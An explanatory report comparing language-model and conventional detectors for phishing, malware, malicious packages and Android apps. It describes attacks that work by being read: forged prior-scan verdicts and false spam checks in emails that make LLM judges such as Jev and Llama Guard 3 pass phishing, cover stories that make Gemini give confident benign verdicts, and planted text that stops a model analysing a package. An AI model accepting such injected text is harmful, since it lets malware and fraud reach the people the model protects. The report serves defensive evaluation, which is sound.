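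Feature-based detectors can also do well on new material. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) cites a classifier trained on a year of files in six formats and tested on files from the following twelve weeks. It caught 94.5 percent of the malware with 1 percent false positives. The paper also cites researchers who turned measurements of Windows programs into prompts for language models and reached only 49 to 73 percent accuracy. The two studies used different files and measures, but their results suggest that a language model's grasp of meaning helps little when its input is mainly numbers.

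*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) reports that small language models, compressed to run on a single computer, were less accurate than trained classifiers on ordinary emails. The best language model reached 81 percent accuracy, and one of the smallest did no better than chance. But the test favoured the classifiers, which had been trained on the dataset's own labels, spam or legitimate. The language models were asked whether an email was phishing or a scam, so a model that correctly recognised an unwanted advertisement as an advertisement would have been marked wrong.

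Language models sometimes recognise malware that older detectors miss. In October 2025, VirusTotal's Code Insight identified a macOS program that no antivirus engine on the service had detected. This is an advantage on samples nobody has seen before, but the program's author had not prepared it to mislead a language model. How well a model detects unfamiliar malware doesn't predict how well it resists deliberate deception.

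### Rewording, tested on both kinds

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of detector on the same reworded emails, which the classifier studies did not do. They had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails, mostly advance-fee frauds, and gave the results to three email filters, three trained classifiers and five language models. The rewriting prompt forbade urgent language, generic greetings and sums of money, and a second version added three examples of successful rewriting. The first three columns of figures show how many of 400 phishing emails each detector missed, and the last shows how many of 400 harmless emails it flagged.

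| Detector | Originals missed | Reworded, missed | Reworded with examples, missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 4 | 49 | 51 | 13 |
| SpamAssassin | 4 | 43 | 60 | 22 |
| Proofpoint | 1 | 27 | 24 | 32 |
| Naive Bayes | 12 | 51 | 64 | 25 |
| Support vector machine | 10 | 57 | 82 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 65 | 73 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28 | 35 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 46 | 63 | 21 |
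| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 34 | 37 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 19 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 76 | 89 | 18 |

Every detector did worse on reworded emails. With examples, the six older detectors missed an average of 59 emails and the five language models 51, a small difference compared with the spread within each group. The clearest pattern is that the three simple classifiers missed more than every language model except Gemini, which missed the most of all. This makes sense, since the prompt removed the words that such classifiers weigh most heavily. Proofpoint missed the fewest emails but raised the most false alarms, while GPT-4o and Claude raised very few.

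The experiment doesn't establish how well the products would work in practice. The researchers tested Gmail by sending the emails to their own accounts, so the filter couldn't see which servers the criminals had used, a clue that rewording doesn't remove. The language models are also two years old. On a second collection of shorter emails, the older detectors missed between 16 and 30 percent of the reworded phishing. These results can't be compared fairly with those for the language models, which cover 400 phishing emails instead of 600.

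The trained classifiers were fairly easy to improve. When Afane and colleagues retrained them on reworded phishing emails, the classifiers' accuracy on such emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the support vector machine reached 94.4 percent. A company with enough examples can do the same, but it usually can't retrain a closed language model this way, though it can change the prompt or switch to another model.

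### Attacks that depend on being read

Rewording affects both kinds of detector, so neither has much advantage against it. Forged verdicts and false explanations exploit a language model's ability to read. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) describes 18 such attacks and variants on 100 phishing emails. The targets were six general language models, the specialised safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and Jev, which belongs to a newer group of systems called decision models.

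A forged verdict, made to look like the result of an earlier check, made Jev pass 24 percent of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. A false spam check marking the email as legitimate made it pass 10 percent. Jev had flagged only 62 emails beforehand, so the true rate for the forged verdict could be anywhere from 15 to 35 percent. The same type of forgery had no effect when Jev was moderating users' messages, so a test on one task is a poor guide to how Jev will perform on another.

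An attacker who kept searching for text that worked succeeded on 13 to 20 of 50 emails against GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general models, and on 6 or 7 of 50 against Jev. Recent progress in language models has evidently not removed this vulnerability, at least when an attacker can make repeated attempts.

The same attack can also affect models very differently. One attack had no effect on Jev, changed between 0 and 28 percent of the general language models' verdicts, and made Llama Guard 3 miss 62 percent of the phishing it had caught. Llama Guard 3's failure shows that building a model specially for safety checks doesn't necessarily make it more robust, but it isn't evidence about feature-based detectors, because Llama Guard 3 is itself a language model. JFrog's weapons text similarly blocked Claude but not ChatGPT. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the file can't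 be sure an attack will work, but loses little by trying.

When a language model does fail, the consequences can be worse. If a signature no longer matches, it raises no alarm, but another detector may still raise one. Choi and colleagues report that Gemini gave its false benign verdicts with high confidence and wrote explanations for them. An analyst who reads a plausible explanation of why a program records keystrokes might dismiss a warning from another tool.

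On the other hand, attempts to mislead a language model are exposed more often. Choi and colleagues found in small pilot tests that adding harmless imported functions to dilute the suspicious ones made the file larger and noisier, and exposed the manipulation. Such dilution is the traditional way to fool a classifier that adds up evidence. A simple classifier can't detect that the added material is out of place unless its developers have measured something that reveals it.

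### Malicious packages and Android apps

The evidence on malicious packages is less direct. Guo and colleagues compared existing detection tools with PyGuard, which combines fixed patterns and a language model. PyGuard raised two false alarms, while the other tools raised between 1,927 and 2,117. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Python packages that both encode data and build web addresses. One requests an image from a program on the same computer, while the other sends the computer's list of user accounts to an outside address. Three rule-based tools flagged the harmless package because they detect these operations regardless of their purpose.

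That is good evidence that understanding context can prevent mistakes, but the comparison probably exaggerates the usual gap. The 1,927 false alarms would be about 41 percent of the 4,757 packages in PyGuard's test even if every package had been harmless, while Guo and colleagues put the usual false positive rate of such tools at 15 to 30 percent, so the test packages were probably unusually difficult for rules. A count of false alarms also doesn't show how either kind of detector would respond to a package written to mislead it.

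*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses pairs of language models to attack three trained classifiers, with one model altering an app's features and the other analysing the result. Adding 200 of the altered examples to the training data made all three classifiers more robust. This is further evidence that defenders can repair feature-based detectors with a modest number of examples, although the repaired classifier may still be open to a new attack. These results don't directly compare language-model analysers with older detectors on attacked packages or apps, though other researchers may have run such a test.

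### Using both kinds together

A second detector that doesn't use a language model could have flagged the Shai-Hulud package that made Claude refuse. Cohen lists three warning signs that such a detector could have found: an installation script in a package of type definitions, a file in the main folder that decoded and ran scrambled text, and a dependency on Bun, a program for running JavaScript that the package didn't need. The text about weapons could not affect any of these checks.

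Attackers can learn to avoid such signs as well. The Python packages in the Hades wave ran their malware when a programmer's code loaded them, so a check for installation scripts would not have been enough. But getting past a scanner that uses both kinds of detector takes more work and testing than pasting in a comment, because the attacker has to disguise how the code starts and what it contacts, as well as write text that stops the model.

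The benefit depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. If a warning from either detector stops a file, the attacker has to defeat both. If a language model reviews the older detector's warnings and can dismiss them, the attacker has to defeat only one, because a cover story that fools the model cancels a correct detection. Microsoft's triage agent works the second way, since it can close alerts that it classifies as false. This ability saves analysts a great deal of time, but it also makes the agent an attractive target.

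Blocking a file on either warning increases false alarms. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. At that ratio, a rule-based tool that flags 15 to 30 percent of harmless packages would raise 11 to 22 false alarms for each malicious package. An operator could reserve automatic blocking for narrow rules, such as one that flags an installation script in a package of type definitions, and send packages flagged by broader rules to a person or a sandbox.

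Two detectors also tend to make mistakes on the same items. In the test by Ahmed and Pourmoafi, both classifiers were wrong on 75 of the 275 emails. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 61, given how many phishing and harmless emails each got wrong. Each was wrong on 24 or 25 emails that the other got right, so combining them could help. Flagging an email when either classifier did would have missed at most 15 of the 163 phishing emails, but it would have flagged at least 85 of the 112 harmless ones. Both classifiers judged only the text. A language model and a check of the sender's domain would have less in common and might share fewer errors.

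An operator should keep the older detector's verdict out of the language model's prompt and use conventional software to combine the two results. The attacks on Jev show that a model may accept a forged verdict in the email itself, and an attacker has more reason to forge one if the model's input normally includes an earlier scan result.

The estimate that 22 percent of Windows programs would escape both Gemini and Defender may also be too low for a determined attacker. Choi and colleagues were not trying to evade Defender, and the ten lost detections were a side effect of text meant for a language model. An attacker targeting both could add the cover story for the model, then keep changing the file until Defender no longer detected it.
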